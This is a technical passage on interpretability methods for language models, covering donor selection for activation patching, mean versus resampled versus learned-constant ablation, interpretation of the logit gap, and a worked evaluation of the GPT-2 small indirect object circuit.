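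Patching in activations from an unrelated donor sentence removes far more than the feature of interest. Suppose the donor for the indirect object sentence is "The old bridge closed last winter because the river had". It differs in topic, grammar and word positions, and it contains no names. If the logit gap collapses after the patch, the circuit carried something necessary for choosing between "Mary" and "John", but the test doesn't show what. It could be which name occurs twice, where that name stood, or just that the sentence has two people in it.

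Activations from a random donor prompt also add information from that prompt. Li and Janson compared the effect of resampling on two tasks. Prompts for the greater-than task share one template, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", and differ only in the noun and the years, so resampling does relatively little damage. The indirect object prompts follow several templates. A sentence about Alice and Bob finding a bone may receive activations from one about Charlie and David having an argument, with a different word at nearly every position. Resampling does much more damage on this task, and some of it probably comes from the mismatch between the sentences.

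### Activations from a minimally changed input

A minimally changed donor differs from the clean prompt in one respect, so everything the two prompts share survives the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such donors for the indirect object task. Here they are with an unrelated sentence for comparison, where the clean prompt names John, Mary and then John again:

| Names in the donor, in order | What changes | Donor's own answer | What the patch tests |
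|---|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | The indirect object's name | Alice | Where the model represents that name |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Both names, in the same pattern | Bob | Where the model represents the names in general |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name occurs twice | John | The indirect object's name and position together |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | John | The indirect object's name, with its position fixed |
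| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | John or Mary | Whether the model uses the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All names, and no repetition | Alice or Bob | Everything the circuit carries about the names |
| None (unrelated sentence) | Names, grammar, topic and positions | Neither name | Anything at all that the circuit carries |

Another useful donor would be Mary, John, John, which moves the indirect object without changing its name. The right answer is still "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on position, so patching them from this donor should push the model towards "John". A donor can therefore reverse the logit gap even when it has the same right answer as the clean prompt.

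Which words researchers change affects which components a search finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three.

Patching with a narrow donor cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country, because both prompts need them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow donors for exploring what each component does, and donors that vary everything in the hypothesis for confirming a whole circuit.

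Li and Janson also object that researchers make each altered prompt from a particular clean one, so the donor's activations still depend on the clean prompt and may reveal useful information about it. This cannot happen with an unrelated donor, a mean or a zero. They still think that altered donors, where they exist, cause less spoofing than the other standard methods, because most of the inserted activations fit the rest of the sentence.

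### Learned constants

Li and Janson propose a replacement of their own, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. For a component $S$ in a model $f$, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(f(x),\; f(x_{[S \leftarrow a]})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's, and the average is over the task's prompts. No formula gives $a^*$, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

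Li and Janson argue that a component's importance is the gap between the full model's performance and the best performance the model could achieve without that component's information. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. For example, the expected damage from a random donor is an average over many possible values, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Since all these replacements delete the same information, they attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

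By this standard, most of the damage measured with the usual methods is spoofing. They ablated every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task. The altered donors in this comparison replaced the names with random different ones:

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with altered donors |
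|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random donor | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Altered donor | 88.9% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. The right-hand column shows how similarly two methods rank the components by importance. Learned constants gave the ranking closest to that from altered donors, and they don't require altered prompts.

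Learned constants also help causal tracing distinguish the layers that matter from those that don't. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject of a factual prompt with a learned constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

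Researchers must retrain learned constants for each component or circuit, which makes them impractical for searches that try thousands of circuits in turn. Components that always carry strong, exact information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the training could bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks.

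That last risk matters less when we overwrite the circuit to see whether the model needs it. The best constant then gives a cautious estimate, since any other constant would make the circuit look more important. But when we overwrite everything else to see whether the circuit can work alone, we are training a large set of constants to help it succeed. With 1,000 connections, the best indirect object circuits showed 32% less damage with learned constants than with altered donors, and 88% less than with random donors. Some of that improvement presumably comes from less spoofing, but we can't tell from this comparison how much comes from the constants helping the circuit.

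### Is the mean ever better than resampling?

Redwood Research uses resampled activations in causal scrubbing. Redwood objected that replacing activations with their mean can take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, can affect performance unpredictably, and removes variation that the model may depend on.

To illustrate the last objection, suppose an activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 8 on the other half, and a later neuron fires only when that activation exceeds 5. The mean is 4, so the neuron never fires under mean ablation. With random donors, it fires half the time, as it does normally. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model, while resampling with many donors runs the model many times and averages the results. The two methods agree if the rest of the model is linear, but a threshold like this one makes them differ.

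OpenAI researchers defended the mean in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models with most of their weights fixed at zero, and tested circuits by replacing everything outside them with means. They gave an answer to each objection:

- Off-distribution values outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on those parts, and in that case they should usually hurt performance.
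- Unpredictable effects should make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make a bad circuit look good.
- To guard against the loss of useful variation, the researchers also ablated the circuit itself and confirmed that the model then failed.

The first two answers work only when the test overwrites the parts outside the circuit. If a researcher instead overwrites the circuit to see whether the model needs it, extra damage makes the circuit look more important than it is, so the same argument is a reason for caution.

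They had another reason for preferring the mean. In one task, a model had to continue a line of Python in a way that depended on whether a variable held a set or a string. The prompts came in pairs that used the same variable name. Patching from the other prompt in a pair left the name intact everywhere, so a circuit could pass without the part that copies the name to the end of the line. Averaging over all the prompts removed the name and showed that this part was missing. Early on, they found that circuits scored well more easily with paired patching but were less satisfying to look at. This is a good argument against closely matched donors but not against random ones, which would usually have had a different variable name and revealed the same omission.

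The best argument for using the mean is that a single donor pushes the model towards that donor's answer, while an average over balanced prompts favours neither answer. Gao and Gao saw this difference when they kept only their circuit and overwrote the other heads. With ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", resampling from a donor gave a logit gap 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than the mean did. With made-up labels there was no such difference. About half the donors had the other label as their right answer, but this affects the gap only if the overwritten heads carry evidence about the answer, as they did with ordinary words.

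Resampling is the better test of the claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, because irrelevant parts should be able to take any of their normal values without affecting the result. The OpenAI researchers call the mean a strictly weaker condition and report that resampling was much harder to satisfy. The mean is more useful for estimating how much worse a model performs without a component when any single donor would also push the model towards a rival answer. It is also safer if the only available donors share part of the task with the clean prompt.

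### When the reference gives away the answer

Gao and Gao also found an error in their tests that shows how easily a donor can spoil a result. Their dataset stored each set of sentences several times in a row with different labels. When they overwrote the heads outside the circuit, they initially took the replacement activations from the next prompt in the file. For their mean ablations, they averaged over prompts with all the labels.

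For made-up labels, the donor was the next prompt, which contained the same sentences with a different made-up pair of labels. Both pairs divided the sentences into the same two classes, so the donor could help the model find the right answer. The score for 79 heads in Qwen3-4B, measured against the full model, was +0.49 nats, which suggested that the circuit did better alone than with the rest of the model. When Gao and Gao took donors and averages only from prompts with the same labels, the score fell to −0.28, a loss of about half the full model's gap of 0.55. The circuit still did better than random heads, which scored −0.65.

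When the labels were ordinary words, the donor was the next prompt, which contained the same sentences with the two labels exchanged. If the clean prompt used "animal" for sentences about animals, the donor used "food" for them, so the patch inserted the opposite rule. Matching the labels reversed the finding on whether the heads first identified in another model, SmolLM3-3B, could carry the part of the preference that follows the examples in the prompt. The mismatched labels had made the circuit look better in one dataset and worse in the other, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount could not have corrected the scores.

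### Selecting and checking donors

Donor prompts should line up with the clean prompt token by token, as they do in the indirect object task, but some comparisons make this impossible. If the clean prompt is "Paris is a city in the country of" and the donor is "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later token, so patching puts the activations for "a" where those for "city" should be. Changing the order of two sentences or misspelling a word causes similar problems. A learned constant avoids them because the same value can be used at every position.

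The first token's activations are usually best left unchanged. Attention heads often attend to this token when nothing else in the prompt is relevant, so replacing its activations can disrupt heads unrelated to the task. Li and Janson kept their models' fixed start token unchanged for this reason. That token is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information that the test needs to remove.

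Each clean prompt should have several donors. A single donor may contain a word or name that pushes the model toward one answer, and averaging the logit gap over many donors reduces this effect. The spread is also worth recording, because an average near zero could mean either that the model has no preference or that different donors push it strongly in opposite directions.

Before patching, researchers should run the model on the donor prompts and measure the gap between the same two answers. If donors for the "Mary" and "John" prompt favour "John" on average, the patch will insert evidence for "John", and the gap will fall further than it would from losing information alone. This helps test what the circuit carries, as with the Louvre donor, but it exaggerates how much the model has lost. In the greater-than task, researchers get neutral donors by changing the first year to one ending in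 "01", so that almost any two digits can complete the second year. They should also check that donors don't share the answer in some other form, as the neighbouring prompts did in Gao and Gao's dataset.

Finally, it helps to repeat the test with another kind of replacement. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's score changes with the method, but some results change little. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a set of heads cut its accuracy on this altered addition to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation chosen for each example. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, and reports that the choice affected the circuits'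 size more than their mechanism.

The design of the test can matter more than the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how likely they are to be backups in the indirect object circuit, and scores each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 when the replacement was zero, 0.75 with the mean, 0.69 with random donors and 0.70 with noise. A method designed to detect backups scored at least 0.94 with all four replacements.

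## Reading the logit gap

The logit gap reduces the output of each run, clean or patched, to one number. If the answer has logit $z_a$ and its rival has logit $z_r$, the gap is

$$G = z_a - z_r$$

### The gap as odds

Softmax gives token $t$ the probability $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_r} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_r}} = e^{G} \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \log \frac{p_a}{p_r} = \log p_a - \log p_r$$

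The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens:

| Gap | Odds of the answer against the rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even |
| 0.7 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 7 to 1 |
| 3.56 | 35 to 1 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 |
| −4 | 1 to 55 |

Wang and colleagues measured a mean gap of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 indirect object sentences, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. In a sentence with exactly these values, the wrong name would have a probability of about 1.4%, and other tokens would share the remaining half or so. The gap doesn't depend on how the model divides that half.

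### Why components add to the gap

Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, $u_t$. Because the stream is the sum of the starting vector $h_0$ and the component outputs $c_k$, the gap is a sum too:

$$G = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u_a - u_r) \cdot \Big(h_0 + \sum_k c_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number by which the last layer normalisation divides the stream. It depends on the whole stream, so the sum is only roughly linear. If $\sigma$ were fixed, each component would add its own amount to the gap regardless of the others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that $\sigma$ varies little between inputs in a trained model, although a large patch could still change it. The formula also leaves out a component's effects through later components, so removing a head can lower the gap by more or less than the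 head's own term.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why they consider the gap a natural unit by imagining a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the gap in every run, but its effect on the probability of the right name depends on the other components. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a component adds 2 to the gap. If the gap starts at −1, the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 73%. If it starts at 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%.

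### Three ways to report a change

Researchers report the effect of a patch as a raw shift, as a fraction of the clean gap, or on a scale set by the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{raw shift} = G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{patched}}$$

$$\text{fractional drop} = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{clean}}}$$

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

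$G_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the gap on the donor prompt, measured between the same two tokens. As an invented example, suppose the clean gap between "Mary" and "John" is +4, and the donor's own answer is "John", with a gap of −4:

| Patched gap | Raw shift | Fractional drop | Normalised score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −25% | 1.125 | The patch strengthened the preference for "Mary" |
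| 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 | No effect |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.75 | "Mary" is still ahead, at 7 to 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 0.5 | The preference is gone |
| −4 | 8 | 200% | 0 | The donor's answer has taken over |
| −5 | 9 | 225% | −0.125 | "John" is further ahead than in the donor's own run |

The normalised score depends on the donor. If the donor had been neutral, with a gap of 0, a patched gap of 0 would have scored 0 instead of 0.5. Two studies can therefore measure the same loss of preference but report different scores, so it helps to give the raw gaps as well.

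Some studies also reverse the scale. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, define the score as above but plot 1 minus it, so 1 in their plots means the model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use a recovery score for which, despite its name, lower is better. It starts at 1 before they patch any heads and reaches 0 when they have patched them all.

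Both fractions become unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose a patch lowers the gap by 2 on each of three prompts, whose clean gaps are 4, 4 and 0.1. The fractional drops are 50%, 50% and 2,000%, which average 700%. Dividing the average drop of 2 by the average clean gap of 2.7 gives a more sensible 74%.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replace a denominator of exactly zero with 1, which prevents a division error but doesn't help with a denominator of 0.1. They also take the denominator's absolute value. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the clean gap can be lower than the corrupted one, and a search for high scores would then favour circuits that make the model more wrong. The absolute value fixes this, but the unpatched model then scores −1 on those prompts instead of 1.

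### Lost evidence or general damage

With an unrelated donor, the logit gap can fall towards 0 because the patch removed evidence for "Mary" or because it damaged the model generally, since a badly damaged model also tends to give the two names similar logits. A donor with its own answer, like the Louvre donor, helps distinguish the two because damage alone is unlikely to take the gap all the way to −4.

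Damage is a bigger problem when researchers restore activations in a corrupted run. The gap there starts at −4, so a patch that breaks the model and brings the gap to 0 gets a normalised score of 0.5, as if it had recovered half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' logits separately as well as the difference between them.

Comparing individual logits between runs requires a common baseline, since adding 1 to every logit has no effect on the model's output. Researchers can subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary, or use log probabilities. In this invented example, three patches all reduce the gap from 4 to 0 while the logits of all other tokens stay the same:

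| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 55.0% | 1.0% | 44.0% |
| "John" rises | 14 | 14 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| Both move | 12 | 12 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 74.7% |
| "Mary" falls | 10 | 10 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% |

If "John" rises to the level of "Mary", the circuit was probably suppressing "John", and the model still predicts a name. If "Mary" falls to the level of "John", the model has mostly stopped predicting either name. This could be due to general damage, or the circuit could have been the main source of support for "Mary". Replacing the names with words such as "the" or "his" would suggest that the model can still use the context, while unrelated words would point to damage. Researchers also need matched controls to measure how much of the shift comes from general damage.

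The probability of other tokens can matter even before a patch. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested OLMoE 1B-7B, an open model that uses only part of its network for each token. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of indirect object prompts, but the right name was its top prediction on only 58.6%. On about 41% of prompts, it ranked function words or punctuation above both names.

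### Comparing the gap with other measures

The usual alternatives are the probability of the answer, its log probability, accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run's output:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
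|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | The answer with one rival | Damage can look like a loss or a recovery |
| Probability | The answer with all other tokens | The same change in logits can have a large or tiny effect |
| Log probability | The answer with all other tokens | Changes little once the answer is near 100% |
| Accuracy | The answer with the top-ranked token | Misses changes that leave the ranking the same |
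| KL divergence | The full output with the clean output | Includes changes unrelated to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change a conclusion about where a model processes a fact. Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL processes facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP blocks at different tokens and added up the effects over all layers. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping tokens, the last subject token had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle subject tokens on probability, but only 1.22 times as much on the logit gap. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit gap. Much of the apparent concentration at the last token therefore came from using probability as the measure.

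Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped only the second "John", the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant a fall of 0.027 or more. One of the two negative name movers caused a fall of 0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using both the logit gap and KL divergence. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability dropped to 0.0005, and they detected neither negative head using probability. They still detected both using the gap because it has no lower limit.

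When many components contribute to an answer, accuracy and rank can make one look decisive only because its contribution happened to push the answer into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda show this in GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where it passes its last competitors, but does not reflect changes elsewhere. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit gap increases only modestly, and then levels off although the gap can keep growing. They still consider accuracy useful for confirming a finished circuit, since the question is often whether the model gets the answer right.

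Accuracy is less suitable for checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit can produce the right answer with a very different confidence from the model's, or give much more probability to irrelevant words. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore reports the KL divergence alongside accuracy.

The KL divergence is also prone to numerical errors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, because rounding turned some very small probabilities into zeros. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines the divergence after ablating each of the 32,477 connections in GPT-2 small. With standard 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the scores on the indirect object task were negative or wrong by more than 10%, as were 45.8% on the greater-than task. The errors did not change which 1,000 connections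 scored highest, so they matter mainly for claims about small effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using more than one measure, since computing several takes little time compared with running the model. They trust the logit gap most when the measures give different results. This is reasonable for testing a claim about the choice between two answers, but the KL divergence is better for testing a claim that a circuit reproduces the model's whole output.

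### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small are head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. Wang and colleagues tested whether they suppress names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, then reversing the sign. The name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Removing a negative head usually raises the logit gap, so an incomplete circuit can look complete. Suppose three positive heads each add 2 to the gap and two negative heads each subtract 1, for a total of 4. A proposed circuit with only two of the positive heads also has a gap of 4, so it scores 100% despite missing three of the five heads. A circuit with all three positive heads and neither negative head scores 150%.

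The same cancellation affects tests of necessity. If a researcher overwrites all five heads, the gap falls by 4, although the positive heads contributed 6. Overwriting the positive and negative heads separately shows both contributions.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed solution is the KL divergence, which increases when the circuit makes the model either too confident or not confident enough. It can also reveal errors that cancel between prompts, such as a gap that is too high on half of them and too low on the other half. But if the heads missing from the circuit cancel each other out on every prompt and have no other effect on the output, the divergence will be zero too.

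Using KL divergence to search for a circuit may not avoid the problem either. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used a fast approximation to patching, scored by KL divergence, to find a circuit for a task about the categories that things belong to. This circuit matched the full model's performance, while no circuit selected by actual patching did. The paper warns that the match might result from leaving out important heads that lower the right answer's logit.

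### Choosing the rival

The gap measures only the model's preference between the tokens that the researcher picks. With "John" as the rival to "Mary", a head that raises every name equally has no effect on the gap. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, because such a head helps the model predict a name but doesn't help it choose between names. If the rival were "the", the same head would change the gap, which would mostly measure whether the model expects a name. If the rival were "Alice", a name that isn't in the sentence, the gap would mostly measure whether the model prefers names that it has already seen.

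The rival should be the answer that the model would give if it lacked the information in the claim. Researchers should choose it before looking at the patched logits, because with tens of thousands of tokens available, they could almost always find a rival that gives a large shift.

When a question has several wrong answers, comparing the right answer's logit with that of just one wrong answer may not be enough. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. This comparison also captures components that help by lowering the wrong options' logits without changing the right answer's logit.

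Some tasks have many right answers as well. In the greater-than task, any later year will do. To preserve the connection with odds, researchers can add up the probabilities of the right answers $A$ and the wrong answers $R$ before taking the logarithm:

$$G = \log \sum_{a \in A} p_a - \log \sum_{r \in R} p_r$$

Xu instead subtracts the mean logit of the invalid years from the mean logit of the valid ones. This gives every year equal weight, including years that the model would almost never predict, so a gap of 5 doesn't mean odds of 148 to 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the gap only for tasks with one right and one wrong token, and a difference in probability for the others, so the effect sizes aren't comparable between tasks.

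A different difficulty arises when an answer consists of several tokens and has no single logit. The simplest solution is to avoid such answers. Xu used only words that are single tokens in all three models under study, and left out years in the 1900s because the models' tokenisers merge their digits. Another option is to score just the first token, provided that the two answers begin differently. To compare whole answers, researchers can add the log probabilities of their tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

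$$G = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid \text{prompt}, a_{<i}) - \sum_j \log p(r_j \mid \text{prompt}, r_{<j})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities because every extra token adds a negative term, so it is fairer to compare answers of equal length. The researcher also has to decide whether to patch only the prompt or the answer's tokens too, since a patch may affect the first token and leave the rest unchanged.

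### A smaller margin with the same answer

Removing a circuit can shrink the logit gap a lot without changing the model's answer. Xu tested this on the greater-than task in OLMo 1B, another open model, by replacing the outputs of five heads with averages. These were the heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the starting year. The gap fell by 1.98 from about 5.0, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points from 99.6%.

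In OLMoE, Xu ablated five heads that attend to the repeated name, as S-inhibition heads do. The logit gap on the indirect object task fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which means the odds favoring the correct name over the repeated one fell from about 52 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the model didn't use these heads.

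Xu's results don't require a special mechanism that shifts the whole output distribution, although Xu suggests that some capabilities in larger models may work this way instead of by deciding which token comes first. If a head contributes 2 to a gap of 5, removing it leaves a gap of 3 and the same answer, but removing three such heads could reverse the preference. Makelov and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring the gap. One of their patches lowered it by 46.7% and changed only 4.2% of the answers, although they have other reasons to think that this patch misrepresents how the model normally works.

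The fall in OLMo's gap is evidence that the five heads contributed to its preference for valid years. The rest of the model still produced the right answer on nearly every prompt, so the heads were not necessary for it. The result doesn't establish what the heads contributed, which may include more than the starting year.

Removing unrelated heads might also have reduced the gap. Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers, and accuracy didn't change. But ablating the selected heads barely changed accuracy either, so testing whether they reduce the gap more than random heads do requires measuring the gap for the random sets too.

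Accuracy in OLMoE is also hard to interpret because other words often outrank both names. Removing five name mover heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, and Xu concludes that these heads determine which token ranks first while the S-inhibition heads determine the margin. But accuracy could have fallen partly because the model became less likely to predict any name. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues. This difference is unexplained, and it suggests that the prompts or set-up differed in an important way.

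### What an average can hide

The gap can vary between prompts as well as between donors. A patch that brings the mean gap to 0 may have removed the preference on every prompt, or reversed it on some and barely changed it on others. Researchers can distinguish these cases by plotting the gap for each prompt, or at least by reporting its spread and how often it is positive.

In Xu's results for Pythia 1B, ablating the name mover and S-inhibition heads together changed the mean logit gap from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The right name was still the model's top prediction on 37.6% of prompts.

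Makelov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small. They patched a single direction in the residual stream that affects which name the name movers attend to. A drop of more than 100% on a prompt means that the model now prefers the wrong name. The average fractional drop was 111.5%, but the model predicted the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. Large reversals on some prompts can outweigh smaller changes on the rest. If the average is taken over each prompt's fractional drop, prompts with small clean gaps can also outweigh the others.

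Averaging over different kinds of donor can also hide where a model stores information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed the names in their prompts in five ways. Each kind of change affected different positions in the sentence, so they plotted the results separately. An average would have mixed positions where the names had changed with positions where they hadn't, and weakened a strong effect that appeared with only one kind of change.

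## A full test worked through on the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads performs most of GPT-2 small's computation on the indirect object task. Each head belongs to the circuit at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit contains about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They tested whether the circuit could do the task alone. Other researchers have since repeated the test with different settings and looked at what the circuit leaves out.

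### Running the circuit alone

To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. They did the same for the circuit's 26 heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The averages came from prompts with three unrelated names.

The averages came from the three-name prompts because those prompts have no repeated name. Every ordinary task prompt has one, so averaging over ordinary prompts would blur which names occur but preserve the signal that one of them is repeated. Wang and colleagues also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. This kept the grammatical information assumed in the task.

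The full model's average logit gap between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and the circuit's gap differed from it by 0.46, or 13%. "Interpretability in the Wild" therefore reports that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. A gap of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's, gives odds of about 22 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, compared with about 35 to 1 for the full model. Researchers call this kind of match circuit faithfulness.

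However, a cruder circuit matched the model even better. Wang and colleagues built it from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers, two of the induction heads and one duplicate token head. Its logit gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, probably because leaving out the negative heads raised the gap enough to make up for the missing helpful heads. This circuit would have looked better on faithfulness alone, so the researchers added two more checks.

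### Completeness

A circuit that contains only one input to an OR gate can have the same logit gap as the model. If we disable that input in both, though, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other one. Wang and colleagues turned this into a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Write $F$ for the average logit gap, $M$ for the model, $C$ for the circuit and $K$ for a set of heads taken from the circuit:

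$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

We knock out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then compare the gaps. If the circuit is complete, the two should stay close whichever heads we choose. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets, far too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways:

- They chose heads at random. The scores were small.
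- They removed a whole group at a time, such as all the name movers. The scores were again small.
- They built sets one head at a time, searching for the largest score. The circuit and the model then differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal gap.

The 13-head circuit failed the first two versions of the test. Knocking out the three name movers reduces the full model's logit gap by only 5% because the backup heads take over, but the 13-head circuit has no backup heads. On the third version, both circuits had similarly large scores.

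The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain why removing these particular combinations made the circuit behave so differently from the full model. The result shows that components outside the 26 heads also help with the task, but doesn't identify them.

### Minimality

A circuit can also pass the completeness test by including too much, since the whole model is complete by definition. The minimality test checks whether each head $v$ in the circuit matters:

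$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = \big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

The researcher first removes a set $K$ of other heads from the circuit, then removes $v$ as well and measures the change. Removing $K$ first keeps substitutes from hiding the effect of $v$. A head passes if at least one choice of $K$ gives a substantial change. These are some of the results:

| Head removed | Removed beforehand | Gap before | Gap after | Change as a share of 3.56 |
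|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate token head | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| An induction head | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| A negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| The first name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| The third name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| A backup name mover | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

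Every head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. That is a low threshold, and because the score is an absolute value, a head can pass even if it lowers the gap. Removing the third name mover raised the gap, although that head is supposed to increase it. The figures also start from a gap of 2.62 for the whole circuit, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

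Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later tested the circuit's connections instead of its heads. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they compared the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing connections they had added at random. They concluded that the circuit contains unnecessary connections, which is possible even if all its heads are necessary. They could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness.

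### Predictions from the mechanism

The checks above treat the circuit as a list of parts. Wang and colleagues also tested their account of what some of the parts do. To compare the position and name signals that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, they patched these four heads from sentences in which one or both signals had changed:

| Name signal | Gap with the original position signal | Gap with the position signal reversed |
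|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The results roughly follow

$$G \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7% of the original gap. Reversing both signals made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A reversal this large is good evidence that these heads carry information the model uses to choose between the names.

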